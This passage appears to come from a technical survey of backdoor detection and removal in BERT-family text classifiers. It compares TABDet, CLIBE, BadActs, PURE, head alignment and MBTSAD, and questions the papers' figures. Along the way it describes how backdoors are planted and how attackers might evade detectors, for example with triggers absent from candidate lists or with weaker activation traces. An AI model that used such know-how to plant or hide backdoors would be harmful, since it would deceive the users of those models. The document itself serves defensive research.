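Both detectors need to insert the trigger, or something close to it, to measure how the attention heads react. The experiments made this fairly easy because the attackers' trigger words came from the Subjectivity Lexicon, a word list compiled for studying opinions in text, and the detectors' 5,486 candidate words came from the same project's lexicons. The papers do not report how many of the triggers were among the candidates. If nearly all of them were, the experiments test whether a detector recognises a trigger that it is almost certain to try.

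A real attacker could use "cf" or an obscure surname instead. If that string is not on the list, AttenTD never inserts it and so cannot measure its effect on attention, however strong.

In *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024) retested AttenTD on RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA models, which are close relatives of BERT, from a public detection challenge. The triggers were words, phrases or sentences. Three of the paper's seven authors had also worked on AttenTD, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. On film-review classifiers, AttenTD had an AUC of 0.60, compared with between 0.94 and 0.97 in the original study. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

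The researchers attribute the low score to noise in the attention signal and to the method's computational inefficiency. Triggers missing from the word list, longer triggers, or thresholds tuned for BERT could also have caused it, and the retest does not distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could test them by giving AttenTD the real triggers for the same models. If its AUC returned to about 0.95, the word search would have caused the low score. If it stayed near 0.60, attention concentration would be less general than the BERT results suggest. Until someone runs this test, it seems too strong to call AttenTD "robust", as Lyu's thesis does.

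### Detection from the model's output

The same 2024 paper proposes a detector called TABDet, which uses only the model's final output, not attention. Lyu and colleagues argue that attention weights and other internal values differ so much between architectures and tasks that a detector using them may need a new design or new thresholds for each type of model. A model's output has a similar meaning across architectures and tasks. If a trigger makes a model give a wrong answer, the model's confidence in the correct answer must fall.

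The paper illustrates this with the sentence "Today is really a good day", where "really" is the trigger. A clean model gives the positive label a probability of 0.9999, and a backdoored one gives it 0.0026. TABDet uses the logarithms of these probabilities, which are about −0.0001 and −5.94.

Because the trigger is unknown, TABDet tries 62,599 five-word sequences from Google Books. It inserts each sequence into eight clean texts, once near the front and once near the end, and records the model's outputs for the 16 resulting texts, or about a million texts per model. Almost none of these sequences will match the trigger exactly, but a partial match is often enough to activate the backdoor. In a test with longer triggers, the classifiers were right on 97 percent of clean texts, 2 percent of texts with the full trigger, and 20 percent of texts with only two of its words.

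The signal comes from a few sequences among tens of thousands, so an average would hide it. If 60 of 62,599 sequences lower the correct label's log-probability from about 0 to −6, the average changes by less than 0.006, but the lowest 0.05 percent of the values are all −6. TABDet therefore summarises the values with a histogram and with quantiles closely spaced at both ends of the distribution. Using plain averages instead lowered the AUC for film-review classifiers from 0.98 to 0.49.

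This summary is also the same size for every task, so TABDet can train one classifier on models for different tasks. The researchers trained it on 210 models, 102 of which had a backdoor, and tested it on another 210. The tasks were sentence classification, question answering, and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text). The table gives the AUC, with a dash where a detector does not apply. PICCOLO estimates how likely each word is to be part of a trigger.

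| Detector | Sentence classification | Question answering | Named entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | 0.50 | – | – |
| AttenTD | 0.60 | – | – |
| PICCOLO | 0.87 | – | 0.72 |
| TABDet, trained on one task | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| TABDet, trained on all three | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Training on all three tasks helped most with sentence classification, which had only 60 training models. The comparison with AttenTD is not entirely fair, since TABDet learned from labelled models in the same challenge and AttenTD did not. TABDet also depends heavily on its candidates. With 24,267 two-word sequences instead of the longer ones, its AUC for sentence classification fell to 0.78.

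Lyu and colleagues also tested TABDet on 20 sentence classifiers, 11 of which had been backdoored by one of two attacks that directly modify a model's embeddings or weights. One of these is the attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding. TABDet detected 10 of the 11 backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that a successful backdoor can be detected from the model's output regardless of which part of the model the attacker changed.

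TABDet's results show that a detector can find inserted triggers without using attention, but they don't establish whether attention concentration occurred in these models. A more informative experiment would add the attention on each five-word sequence to the inputs of TABDet's classifier and test whether its accuracy improved.

### Triggers without a fixed form

All these searches assume that a particular string activates the backdoor. If the trigger is a syntactic pattern or a writing style, there is no such string to find, and Lyu and colleagues list style triggers as a limitation of TABDet. PICCOLO can sometimes find words that imitate a syntactic trigger, but only for certain clean texts. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that if the clean texts were chosen at random, the recovered words would reach an attack success rate of 80 percent in fewer than one in 20 cases.

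CLIBE looks for a small change in a model's weights that activates the backdoor, rather than an input that activates it. Zeng and colleagues reason that a backdoored model contains neurons that lead to the target label and are usually inactive on clean texts. A small weight change could activate these neurons without a trigger, and it should then affect how the model classifies nearly all texts. A clean model has no such mechanism, so a change that forces a few texts into the wrong class should work less well on others.

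CLIBE tests every ordered pair of labels, for example from negative to positive. It first collects texts that the model labels negative with high confidence, such as 90 percent or more. These can come from a general source such as Wikipedia. It then adjusts the query, key and value matrices in one attention layer until a few of these texts receive the positive label. If W is one of the matrices, the adjusted version is

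(1 + δ) ⊙ W

where δ is a matrix of small numbers and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. CLIBE limits the size of every column of δ, because a large enough change could make any model give the same label to every text.

Even a small change can fit a few texts too closely. To prevent this, CLIBE lets the change affect only the first ten tokens of each text and takes the remaining vectors from another text run through the original model.

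CLIBE then tries the adjusted model on the texts it did not use for the adjustment. For each text, it subtracts the highest score of any other label from the score of the target label. If the change works generally, the differences should be similar from text to text. CLIBE sorts them into intervals and calculates the entropy, which is 0 if all the values are in one interval and 3.0 if they are spread evenly over 20. It repeats the procedure for all pairs of labels, two for a sentiment classifier and 12 for a four-topic classifier. If the lowest entropy is below a threshold, it reports a backdoor.

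Averaging the differences would be simpler, but an attacker could evade it by training the backdoor to give the target label with 60 percent confidence instead of 99 percent, which would lower the average without spreading the values.

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on three attacks, whose triggers were a writing style, a syntactic pattern, and continuations written by a language model. Across four classification tasks and two types of transformer, the average AUC was above 0.95 and the average F1 score was above 0.90. They also examined 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one that very probably had a backdoor.

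CLIBE adjusts an attention layer because Zeng and colleagues had observed that the tokens in triggered sentences receive high attention scores. But it does not measure the attention weights, so its results do not show whether distributed triggers cause attention to concentrate. Adjusting the feed-forward weights by the same amount would show whether the attention layers have a special role.

The results are some evidence that backdoors rely on neurons that are inactive on clean texts. Zeng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that a small weight change can move clean texts to the target label if the network has a backdoor but not if it is clean. However, CLIBE does not identify the neurons, and it could also work if the backdoor were a direction spread over many units.

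### Checking each input

A defender can also examine each text as it arrives. This is a different problem from searching for a trigger, because an attacker who uses the backdoor has already put the trigger in the text.

One approach is to delete suspicious words and classify the remaining text. ONION (2021) deletes words that make a text much less fluent, such as a stray "cf". AttDef (2023) first uses an ELECTRA model to pick out texts that may contain a trigger, then deletes the words that contribute disproportionately to the prediction. IMBERT (2023) ranks words by gradient or self-attention and deletes the highest-ranking ones. Like AttDef, it relies on the trigger's influence on the model rather than its effect on fluency.

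BadActs, by Yi and colleagues, leaves the text unchanged and corrects the model's activations. It uses all the hidden-state coordinates after BERT's twelve layers, 9,216 in total. From a small set of clean texts, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate. For a new text, it then calculates

normal share = (coordinates within three standard deviations of their clean mean) / (all coordinates)

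If the activations of a clean text follow a normal distribution, about 0.27 percent of the coordinates, or 25 of the 9,216, should be outside their ranges. A text with many more is suspicious. Yi and colleagues set the threshold so that 20 percent of clean texts also count as suspicious. That rate would be far too high if BadActs rejected suspicious texts, but it only corrects their activations.

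To make the correction, BadActs uses a second set of ranges. It makes each range as narrow as it can while keeping the model's outputs on clean texts close to the original ones. Any activation outside its range moves to the nearest limit:

corrected activation = max(lower limit, min(activation, upper limit))

If a coordinate's range is −0.8 to 1.2 and the trigger raises its activation to 3.0, BadActs replaces the 3.0 with 1.2. An activation of 0.5 stays as it is.

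### How well BadActs recognises triggered texts

Yi and colleagues tested all this on BERT classifiers for film reviews (SST-2), business reviews (Yelp), offensive language (HSOL) and news topics (AG News). Their triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a biblical writing style and a syntactic pattern, and they altered 20 percent of the training texts.

The table shows how well BadActs and three earlier methods distinguish triggered texts from clean ones. The values are AUCs in percent, averaged over the four datasets. STRIP and RAP alter the input and observe how the prediction changes. DAN measures how far a text's internal representation is from those of clean texts.

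| Trigger | STRIP | RAP | DAN | BadActs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 53.5 | 66.1 | 88.0 | 97.5 |
| Fixed sentence | 51.7 | 74.6 | 76.7 | 97.8 |
| Bible style | 51.7 | 51.5 | 90.7 | 96.1 |
| Syntactic pattern | 50.7 | 55.8 | 89.0 | 91.8 |

On average, BadActs recognises inserted triggers slightly better than style triggers and clearly better than syntax triggers. DAN, which also uses internal activations, does better on style and syntax triggers than on inserted ones. The results for BadActs also vary by dataset. For the Bible style, its AUC is 87.4 percent on SST-2 and at least 98.3 percent on the other three datasets.

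These results also suggest that an inserted word disturbs many coordinates. BadActs counts all 9,216 equally, and about 25 would be expected to fall outside their ranges in a clean text. If a trigger pushed only five more outside, the difference would be easy to miss. The disturbances also seem to be large. When Yi and colleagues widened the range from three standard deviations to five, the average AUC over all triggers fell only from 95.8 to 92.0 percent.

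Some of the disturbance could come from the wording itself, since a review in the style of the Bible probably causes unusual activations in a clean model too. The tests in which BadActs corrects the activations are better evidence because they show whether the unusual activations influence the label.

### Attack success after each defence

The next table shows the average attack success rate over the four datasets, without a defence and with each of three methods.

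| Trigger | No defence | ONION | AttDef | BadActs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 25.8% | 28.7% | 9.9% |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0% | 87.0% | 73.3% | 15.5% |
| Bible style | 90.2% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 35.7% |
| Syntactic pattern | 98.5% | 96.2% | 93.1% | 34.6% |

(For the syntactic pattern on SST-2, Yi and colleagues give the same figure, 51.21 percent, for attack success and for accuracy on triggered texts. With two labels these should add up to 100, and the paper's overall average also implies an attack success rate of 48.79 percent, which is the value used here.)

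Deleting suspicious words works fairly well against rare-word triggers but poorly against fixed-sentence triggers. ONION struggles with these sentences because they are fluent. AttDef looks for influential words, but deleting one or two of them may leave a working trigger if, as the TABDet experiments found, two words of a longer trigger are often enough to activate the backdoor. Neither method does much against style or syntax triggers, which don't depend on any single word.

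BadActs also appears much weaker against style and syntax triggers than against inserted triggers, but part of this difference again comes from the rewriting. A clean film-review model misclassifies 19.6 percent of the SST-2 texts rewritten in the Bible style, and these errors count as successful attacks, so even a perfect defence would only bring the attack success rate down to about this level.

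We can use the clean models' error rates to calculate how much of the backdoor's effect BadActs removes:

share removed = (attack success without defence − attack success with BadActs) / (attack success without defence − clean model's error rate)

On the three datasets with two labels, the average share is 95 percent for rare words, 89 percent for the fixed sentence, 76 percent for syntax and 67 percent for style. Inserted triggers are still easier to neutralise than syntax or style triggers, but the gap is smaller than the raw rates suggest. The most extreme case is the syntactic trigger on the offensive-language dataset. A clean model already gets 39.7 percent of these texts wrong, so the attack success rate of 46.3 percent is less of a failure than it looks.

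### The cost for clean texts

On average, the backdoored models classified 93.5 percent of clean texts correctly without a defence, 93.1 percent with BadActs, 88.9 percent with AttDef and 88.1 percent with ONION.

AttDef reduced accuracy most on the offensive-language dataset, from 94.8 to 82.0 percent. In a clean text, the words that contribute most to the prediction are usually relevant to the correct label. An offensive comment may contain only one insult and look harmless without it. Like attention concentration, a strong influence on the label is therefore not specific to triggers.

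BadActs loses little clean accuracy partly because it leaves most clean texts unchanged. When Yi and colleagues corrected the activations for every text, clean accuracy fell to 90.7 percent, while the attack success rate fell only from 23.9 to 22.3 percent. Correcting only suspicious texts is therefore worthwhile, although the exact threshold matters little. With a threshold that flagged 10 percent of clean texts, clean accuracy was 93.3 percent and the attack success rate was 27.2 percent. With one that flagged 40 percent, they were 92.6 and 22.7 percent.

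Even correcting every text led to a loss of just under three percentage points, far less than the 20 points that BERT models lost when researchers disabled their hijacking heads. Correcting the activations also lowered attack success far more than disabling the heads did. This is fairly strong evidence that unusual activations carry the backdoor's effect, and that a defender can suppress them without badly damaging ordinary classification. We can't tell from this which coordinates matter, because BadActs limits all of them at once.

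A defence that relies on unusual activations could be vulnerable to attacks designed to leave weaker traces. Yi and colleagues therefore trained further SST-2 models whose activations on triggered texts stayed closer to normal, and used BadActs to correct the activations for every text. The share of triggered texts that received the correct label fell from 81.1 to 75.0 percent for rare words and from 68.8 to 67.3 percent for the fixed sentence. It fell further for distributed triggers, from 46.3 to 38.4 percent for style and from 57.2 to 43.6 percent for syntax. Some coordinates remained far from their normal values even after this training, which may be why BadActs still worked as well as it did.

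## Removing a backdoor by changing heads, attention or neurons

BadActs corrects activations each time the model classifies a text, so the backdoor stays in the weights. A repair changes the model once, before anyone uses it, but the defender has to decide what to change. A researcher who has the trigger can look for the heads that react to it, as Lyu did, though Lyu pruned those heads only to study them. A defender who has only clean texts has to identify the affected heads or neurons by a property they also show on those texts.

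### Heads that spread their attention on clean text

Zhao and colleagues looked for such a property in attention heads. They borrowed the idea from Fine-Pruning, a defence for image and speech models that removes neurons inactive on clean inputs. An attention head's weights always sum to 1, so the head cannot be inactive in the same sense, but it can spread them so evenly that no token stands out. This is why the variance of the [CLS] token's attention on clean texts was low in their pilot experiment (below 0.0005 for head 6 of the last layer). The other four heads that "bb" captured showed a similar pattern. A defender can measure this variance on clean texts without knowing the trigger.

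A head that divided its attention equally among eight of 256 tokens and ignored the rest would have a variance just under 0.0005, so a variance that low does not imply even attention. More importantly, the pilot experiment shows that captured heads have low variance on clean text, but a defender needs to know what proportion of low-variance heads are captured, which Zhao and colleagues do not report. Some of those heads may just be averaging over the whole text.

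### PURE's pruning loop

Zhao and colleagues based a repair method, PURE, on this observation. The defender first fine-tunes the downloaded model on clean training texts and calculates each head's average variance on a separate validation set. The defender then removes the head with the lowest variance, checks the model's accuracy on the validation set, and repeats until accuracy falls below 85 percent. PURE disables heads the same way as in the experiments with a known trigger.

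The defender uses the fine-tuned model only to identify which heads to remove, then removes those heads from the downloaded model and fine-tunes it. A BERT sentiment classifier usually starts at about 92 percent accuracy, so the loop can lower accuracy by about seven points, which the second round of fine-tuning has to recover. A lower threshold removes more heads and can weaken the backdoor further, but it may also reduce clean accuracy.

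The loop stops before reaching some affected heads. It also misses affected heads that are useful on clean text, such as head 11, which moved its attention from "bad" to "bb" in the short film example. A head that attends to sentiment words has a high variance on clean text, so the loop leaves it in place.

(Head 11 is an awkward example, since Zhao and colleagues also list it among the heads with low variance on clean text. Both could be true if it concentrates on "bad" in a sentence of seven tokens but spreads its attention in a long review.)

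### A penalty on concentrated attention

To deal with the remaining heads, PURE adds a penalty to the final fine-tuning. The penalty uses the L2 norm of the [CLS] token's attention weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. With ten tokens, the norm is 0.32 if every token receives 0.1, and 0.91 if one token receives 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. The training objective is

loss = classification loss + μ · Σ λₗ · (sum of the norms of the heads in layer l), summed over the layers

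The number μ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Zhao and colleagues used 0.15 for word triggers. When they raised it much further, clean accuracy tended to fall and attack success to rise, because a damaged classifier makes more mistakes. The coefficient λₗ is larger for layers whose remaining heads have a lower average variance on clean text, on the assumption that the backdoor affects those layers more.

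The defender trains only on clean texts, so the penalty never acts on the trigger. It can work only if a head that learns to spread its attention over ordinary words also does so when the trigger appears, which isn't guaranteed. A head with perfectly even attention on clean text already has the lowest possible norm, so the penalty doesn't change it, however strongly it reacts to "bb". In principle, pruning should deal with the heads that look idle on clean text, and the penalty with those that concentrate on ordinary words.

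### PURE's results for word triggers

Zhao and colleagues used three attacks to plant backdoors in BERT with their rare trigger words. BadNets trains the model on altered texts. RIPPLe, by Kurita and colleagues, adds a term to the training loss that makes the backdoor more effective after fine-tuning. Layer-wise poisoning (LWP) plants the backdoor in all the hidden layers so that it lasts longer. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on clean SST-2 sentences. The table shows attack success after ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, maximum-entropy fine-tuning (which first disrupts the model by training it towards uncertain answers) and PURE. Each figure is an average of five runs.

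| Attacker's data | Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Higher learning rate | Maximum entropy | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BadNets | 83.2% | 38.5% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| IMDB | RIPPLe | 97.4% | 54.2% | 23.2% | 11.9% |
| IMDB | LWP | 98.3% | 86.0% | 88.5% | 14.6% |
| SST-2 | BadNets | 100% | 99.1% | 86.4% | 14.6% |
| SST-2 | RIPPLe | 99.9% | 74.5% | 85.3% | 10.5% |
| SST-2 | LWP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.1% |

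PURE does best in every row, and clean accuracy is only 0.7 to 1.6 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, but it took about twice as long to run. It failed only against layer-wise poisoning by an attacker who has the user's own dataset, where it too left attack success at 57.8 percent in RoBERTa and 76.2 percent in DistilBERT.

Zhao and colleagues also put a clean BERT through the same procedures. It labelled 10.3 percent of negative texts with an inserted trigger word as positive after PURE, and 8.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. These are ordinary mistakes, so about 10 percent is the lowest attack success rate one could reasonably expect. Taking 10.3 percent as the floor, PURE removed about 95 percent of the BadNets effect for an attacker with SST-2, nearly all of the RIPPLe effect, and only about a third of the LWP effect.

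With the trigger known, removing every drifting head from the IMDB models still left the attack working on about two thirds of triggered inputs. PURE can do better without the trigger, but it also fine-tunes the model with the attention penalty after removing heads, which the IMDB experiment did not do.

### What pruning and the penalty each contribute

Zhao and colleagues tested the two parts of PURE separately on BERT. Both versions include fine-tuning on clean texts.

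| Attacker's data | Attack | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BadNets | 34.9% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| IMDB | RIPPLe | 57.5% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| IMDB | LWP | 21.1% | 83.6% | 14.6% |
| SST-2 | BadNets | 46.5% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| SST-2 | RIPPLe | 25.7% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| SST-2 | LWP | 97.8% | 100% | 71.1% |

Against BadNets and RIPPLe, the penalty alone does about as well as the full method. Pruning alone is much weaker, and its effect varies widely between runs. For BadNets prepared on IMDB, the standard deviation over five runs was 35 points, as large as the average, so pruning must have removed most of the backdoor in some runs and little of it in others. PURE's success against these two attacks therefore depends little on the finding that led to it, which is that captured heads have low variance on clean text.

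Layer-wise poisoning (LWP) differs in that neither pruning nor the penalty is reliable alone, and the combination is clearly better. Pruning also protects clean accuracy, which for LWP prepared on SST-2 was 86.6 percent with only the penalty and 88.9 percent with both. Zhao and colleagues explain that unpruned low-variance heads raise λₗ for their layers, and the stronger penalty then flattens the attention of heads that should focus on meaningful words.

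The comparison between ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with the penalty is unusually well controlled, because both use the same starting model, texts, learning rate and number of passes through the data. For BadNets on SST-2, adding the penalty lowered attack success from 100 to 14.3 percent and clean accuracy only from 91.5 to 91.2 percent. Neither extra training nor general damage to the model can explain this. The result is better evidence that the backdoor needs concentrated attention than the experiments that disabled whole heads, but it is not quite conclusive. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much attention the trigger receives after the repair, and the penalty could also have disturbed weights that ordinary fine-tuning leaves alone.

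### Aligning heads that behave alike

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, by Jin, Li and colleagues, selects heads by their similarity to one another. If the trigger is the easiest clue to the label, several heads may attend to it and produce nearly identical attention matrices. On ordinary text, these heads would attend to different words.

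Jin and colleagues compare two heads by writing each attention matrix as a single list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity of the lists. In a version of Llama 2 with a BadNets backdoor, the 99th percentile of similarity between heads was 0.915 on clean inputs and 0.992 on triggered ones. They present this as a difference between backdoored and clean models, but both figures come from the same backdoored model. An odd word might also make heads more alike in a clean model.

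Similar heads are not always harmful, so the method also considers how much each head influences the model's classification loss L. If H is the head's output, its importance is the average size of Hᵀ(∂L/∂H), which estimates how strongly the loss responds when the output changes. The two measures give a safety score:

safety = 1 − [α · (highest similarity to any other head) + (1 − α) · (importance / highest importance of any head)]

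If α is 0.7, a head with a highest similarity of 0.99 and a relative importance of 0.8 scores 1 − (0.693 + 0.24), or about 0.07. A head with a similarity of 0.2 and an importance of 0.1 scores 0.83. With a threshold of 0.3, the first head is suspicious because its score is below 0.3, and the second is safe because its score is above 0.7. Heads with scores in between belong to neither group.

The next step trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention matrix of the safe heads, Ā. The alignment loss is

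alignment loss = Σ ‖Aₕ − Ā‖², summed over the suspicious heads

where the double bars mean that the method squares the differences between entries and adds them up. The safe heads stay fixed during this step. Since all the suspicious heads move towards the same average, they should become more alike, not less. So if alignment removes the backdoor, it does so by changing what these heads attend to, and their similarity is a symptom rather than the cause.

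Alignment can also destroy useful information, so the defender then fine-tunes the model on a small number of clean texts. The best learning rate was 0.0002 for safe heads and 40 times lower, 0.000005, for suspicious ones. Suspicious heads get the lower rate because Jin and colleagues worry that ordinary fine-tuning could reactivate the backdoor.

The method seems to need an input that contains the trigger, though not a description of the trigger. In the deployment that Jin and colleagues describe, the model processes users' texts until one of them makes many heads unusually similar, and the defender uses that text to select the suspicious heads. The defender would therefore have to wait for an attack before repairing the model, whereas PURE can repair a model beforehand. The importance formula also requires a label, and the defender doesn't know the correct label of a suspicious text. Jin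 and colleagues do not state whether the similarities in their main experiments came from triggered inputs.

### Results of alignment and fine-tuning

The table gives the results for BERT sentiment classifiers with a BadNets backdoor. The scores are averages of five runs.

| Repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.67% | 92.65% |
| Fine-Pruning | 26.36% | 92.28% |
| PURE | 16.98% | 90.64% |
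| Maximum entropy | 15.23% | 91.48% |
| Head-wise fine-tuning only | 53.37% | 92.39% |
| Alignment only | 18.36% | 83.39% |
| Alignment and head-wise fine-tuning | 11.23% | 91.09% |

The full method has the lowest attack success rate, though it is less than six percentage points below PURE's. If a clean model makes as many mistakes here as in Zhao and colleagues' control, 11.23 percent is close to the lowest rate a defense could be expected to reach.

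Maximum-entropy fine-tuning does slightly better than PURE in this comparison, but when Zhao and colleagues tested it against BadNets on BERT and SST-2, the attack still succeeded 86.4 percent of the time. The attack was probably easier to remove in one study than in the other, so small differences between repairs in different papers mean very little.

Fine-tuning alone removes nearly half of the attack's success. Alignment removes much more but costs over nine points of clean accuracy. The calculation used earlier for disabled heads shows whether this damage could explain the effect. If alignment makes the model guess on a share q of inputs, then

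q = (92.65 − 83.39) / (92.65 − 50) = 0.22

and guessing would lower attack success by 0.22 × (99.67 − 50), or about 11 points. The actual fall was 81 points, so alignment must do something more specific to the backdoor. Some of the remaining 18.36 percent may be ordinary mistakes by the damaged classifier, which would explain why attack success fell further once fine-tuning had restored its accuracy.

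The results are weaker for larger models. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 sentiment classifier, the full method lowered attack success from 88.73 to 25.61 percent. Alignment alone lowered it slightly further, to 23.41 percent, so fine-tuning may have restored a small part of the backdoor.

### Copying attention from a retrained model

*MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) changes the attention patterns of the whole model, whereas PURE and the alignment method both select which heads to treat differently. It needs 20 percent of the clean training data, but not the trigger or an official copy of the pre-trained weights.

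The defender first makes three altered copies of each clean text by splitting some words at random points, so that "funny" may become "fu nny", and keeps the labels the same. The defender then retrains the backdoored model on these texts to produce a teacher. In the next step, called attention distillation, the original backdoored model is the student and learns to match the teacher on the same altered texts.

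For each layer, the method squares every attention weight and adds the results over the heads. If A₁ to A_c are the attention matrices of a layer's c heads, this gives

E = A₁² + … + A_c²

where the squaring applies to each entry. A weight of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so concentrated attention dominates E. The method scales the teacher's and student's matrices to length 1 and penalises the distance between them. It also penalises differences between their hidden states and mistakes in the student's classifications.

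Ding and colleagues tested the method on BERT models with three backdoors: BadNets, LWP and the embedding attack, which changes only the trigger word's embedding. The table shows attack success on SST-2. Reinitialisation replaces the last transformer layer's weights with random ones before fine-tuning, and Fine-mixing combines the model's weights with the official pre-trained weights.

| Repair | BadNets | LWP | Embedding attack |
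|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.88% | 94.41% | 95.17% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 65.02% | 93.43% | 93.78% |
| Reinitialisation | 27.96% | 47.15% | 90.02% |
| Fine-Pruning | 16.18% | 18.53% | 78.40% |
| Retraining on split words | 33.38% | 25.98% | 38.38% |
| MBTSAD | 9.65% | 15.90% | 12.83% |
| Fine-mixing | 15.79% | 12.39% | 11.18% |

On SST-2, MBTSAD is about as effective as Fine-mixing without needing the official weights, and it preserves clean accuracy slightly better. On IMDB, the attack success rate was still between 9.64 and 17.24 percent after MBTSAD, compared with 7.56 to 9.30 percent after Fine-mixing.

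The student keeps much less of the backdoor than its teacher, so it can't simply be copying the teacher's behaviour. One possible reason is that the distillation step uses a learning rate of 0.0005, 25 times that of the retraining step, and higher rates can weaken a backdoor on their own. Ding and colleagues' ablation can be used to check this because it removes parts of the loss and keeps the other settings. With only the classification term, attack success on SST-2 was still 53.83 percent for BadNets, so the learning rate is not the whole explanation.

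The ablation also shows that matching hidden states matters more to this "attention distillation" than matching attention. Averaged over the three attacks and two datasets, attack success rose by about 17 points without the hidden-state term and about 11 without the attention term. The effect of leaving out the attention term ranged from a 24-point rise for the embedding attack on SST-2 to a slight drop for BadNets on IMDB.

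Splitting words may work because it fills the clean data with odd fragments, which teaches the model that an unfamiliar string does not determine the label. Ding and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea by inserting the non-trigger string "cb" into clean texts. This lowered attack success to 39.80 percent for BadNets but did almost nothing against LWP or the embedding attack. They conclude that word splitting was the best way to alter the texts for all three attacks, but in their own results EDA, a set of simple text edits, did better against BadNets, lowering attack success to 27.19 percent.

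### Six ways of choosing heads to prune

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* compares six ways of choosing which heads to remove from BERT. The first removes the heads whose key weights have the smallest loss gradients on clean data, and the second adds a penalty on the model's weights. The third is a layer-wise version of the variance method that removes 20 percent of heads in the early layers and up to 80 percent in the deeper ones. The fourth combines several models with heads removed at random, the fifth uses reinforcement learning, and the sixth uses an estimate of each head's uncertainty. All except the layer-wise and random methods explicitly use validation accuracy to decide when to stop or backtrack.

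The introduction describes pruning as a defence that works without clean data, but the experiments, like PURE's, use 60,570 clean training texts. The comparison also includes no word triggers, so it can't show which selection rule best finds heads captured by "cf".

It does, however, include something close to a random control. For the syntactic trigger, the attack success rate was 37.4 percent after removing the lowest-variance heads and 37.5 percent after removing random heads, both only slightly below the 41.7 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing heads by low variance therefore worked no better than choosing them at random in this case. But the random method also combines several pruned models, which may have helped it. Gradient-based selection did better, at 31.7 percent.

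(The figures for ordinary fine-tuning and PURE are almost exactly those that Zhao and colleagues reported, even though the two papers describe different test sets. They are probably copied from the earlier paper, which makes small differences between the methods unreliable.)

Gradient-based pruning removes heads that have little effect on the loss, while the alignment method treats heads with a large effect as suspicious. Both criteria could be right if the methods measure this effect on different texts. A head that responds only to the trigger should have little effect on the loss for clean texts and a large effect for triggered texts.

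### Pruning neurons and training added layers

Fine-Pruning, which prunes neurons instead of heads, did fairly well against BadNets in the two tables above, but it left 52.11 percent attack success on IMDB and 78.40 percent for the embedding attack on SST-2. The last result makes sense because the embedding attack adds no new weights to the encoder that a defender could prune. Neurons that ordinary words activate may well pass on the altered embedding's signal. Shen and colleagues found with their own attack that pruning inactive neurons can also reduce clean accuracy without weakening the triggers.

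In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) leave the backdoored neurons in place and try to outweigh their effect. They consider users who freeze a downloaded model and train only small layers added to it. LoRA, a common method of this kind, adds weights equal to 0.47 percent of RoBERTa's parameters. Training such small layers in the ordinary way usually leaves the backdoor intact.

Kim and colleagues' method adds two terms to the training loss. One rewards large weights in the added layers, which the attacker never touched, to give them more influence on the result. The other penalises the L2 norm of the [CLS] token's attention, as PURE does. They first tried deleting the tokens that received the most attention, but this often reduced clean accuracy sharply.

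They tested the method on Shen and colleagues' attack, among others. In RoBERTa sentiment classifiers, it lowered attack success from 100 percent to between 4.64 and 9.04 percent, depending on the type of added layer, and clean accuracy fell by one to two points. They counted an attack as successful if any of six triggers changed the label, but only for texts that a benign model classified correctly. This excludes most ordinary mistakes, so the figures are not directly comparable with PURE's.

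This method suppresses the backdoor rather than removing it, because the original weights never change. A user who discarded the added layers and reused the downloaded model would presumably have the whole backdoor again.

### Fine-tuning, damage and other explanations

Almost every repair ends with training on clean texts, so a fall in attack success may have little to do with the heads or neurons the defender selected. A repair's result is therefore meaningful only when compared with fine-tuning alone in the same experiment, because the effect of fine-tuning differs greatly between studies. Fine-tuning left BadNets' attack success at 100 percent in one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, at 65 percent in Ding and colleagues', and at 53 percent in Jin and colleagues', which used separate learning rates for different heads.

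In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2025) substitute the modules that matter most to the backdoor instead of retraining the model. Fine-tuning therefore can't explain why the repair works, although damage from the substitution still could.

Fine-tuning a model after removing parts of it can repair damage to ordinary classification, so high clean accuracy at the end doesn't show that the removal was precise. Suppose a defender removes 40 attention heads at random, which harms both ordinary classification and the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean texts then restores ordinary classification but not the backdoor, because the training data contains no triggered texts. The final model would have high clean accuracy and low attack success even though the defender didn't know where the backdoor was.

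Reinitialising the last layer requires no search for the backdoor, yet it lowered BadNets' attack success on SST-2 to 27.96 percent, with a clean accuracy of 89.95 percent. Much of the success of a more selective repair against BadNets could come from the same crude damage to the model. Such damage works less well when the backdoor is in the lower layers or the embeddings. For LWP on IMDB, reinitialisation left attack success at 92.24 percent, compared with 16.26 percent for MBTSAD.

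A random control would measure this effect directly, but none of these studies reports one for heads and word triggers. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports one for models that process both images and text. Removing the parts of the image that attract abnormal attention lowered attack success to between 0 and 3.14 percent for three attacks, while removing 90 percent of the image parts at random left it between 98.83 and 100 percent. The reduction in this case therefore depended on which parts were removed.

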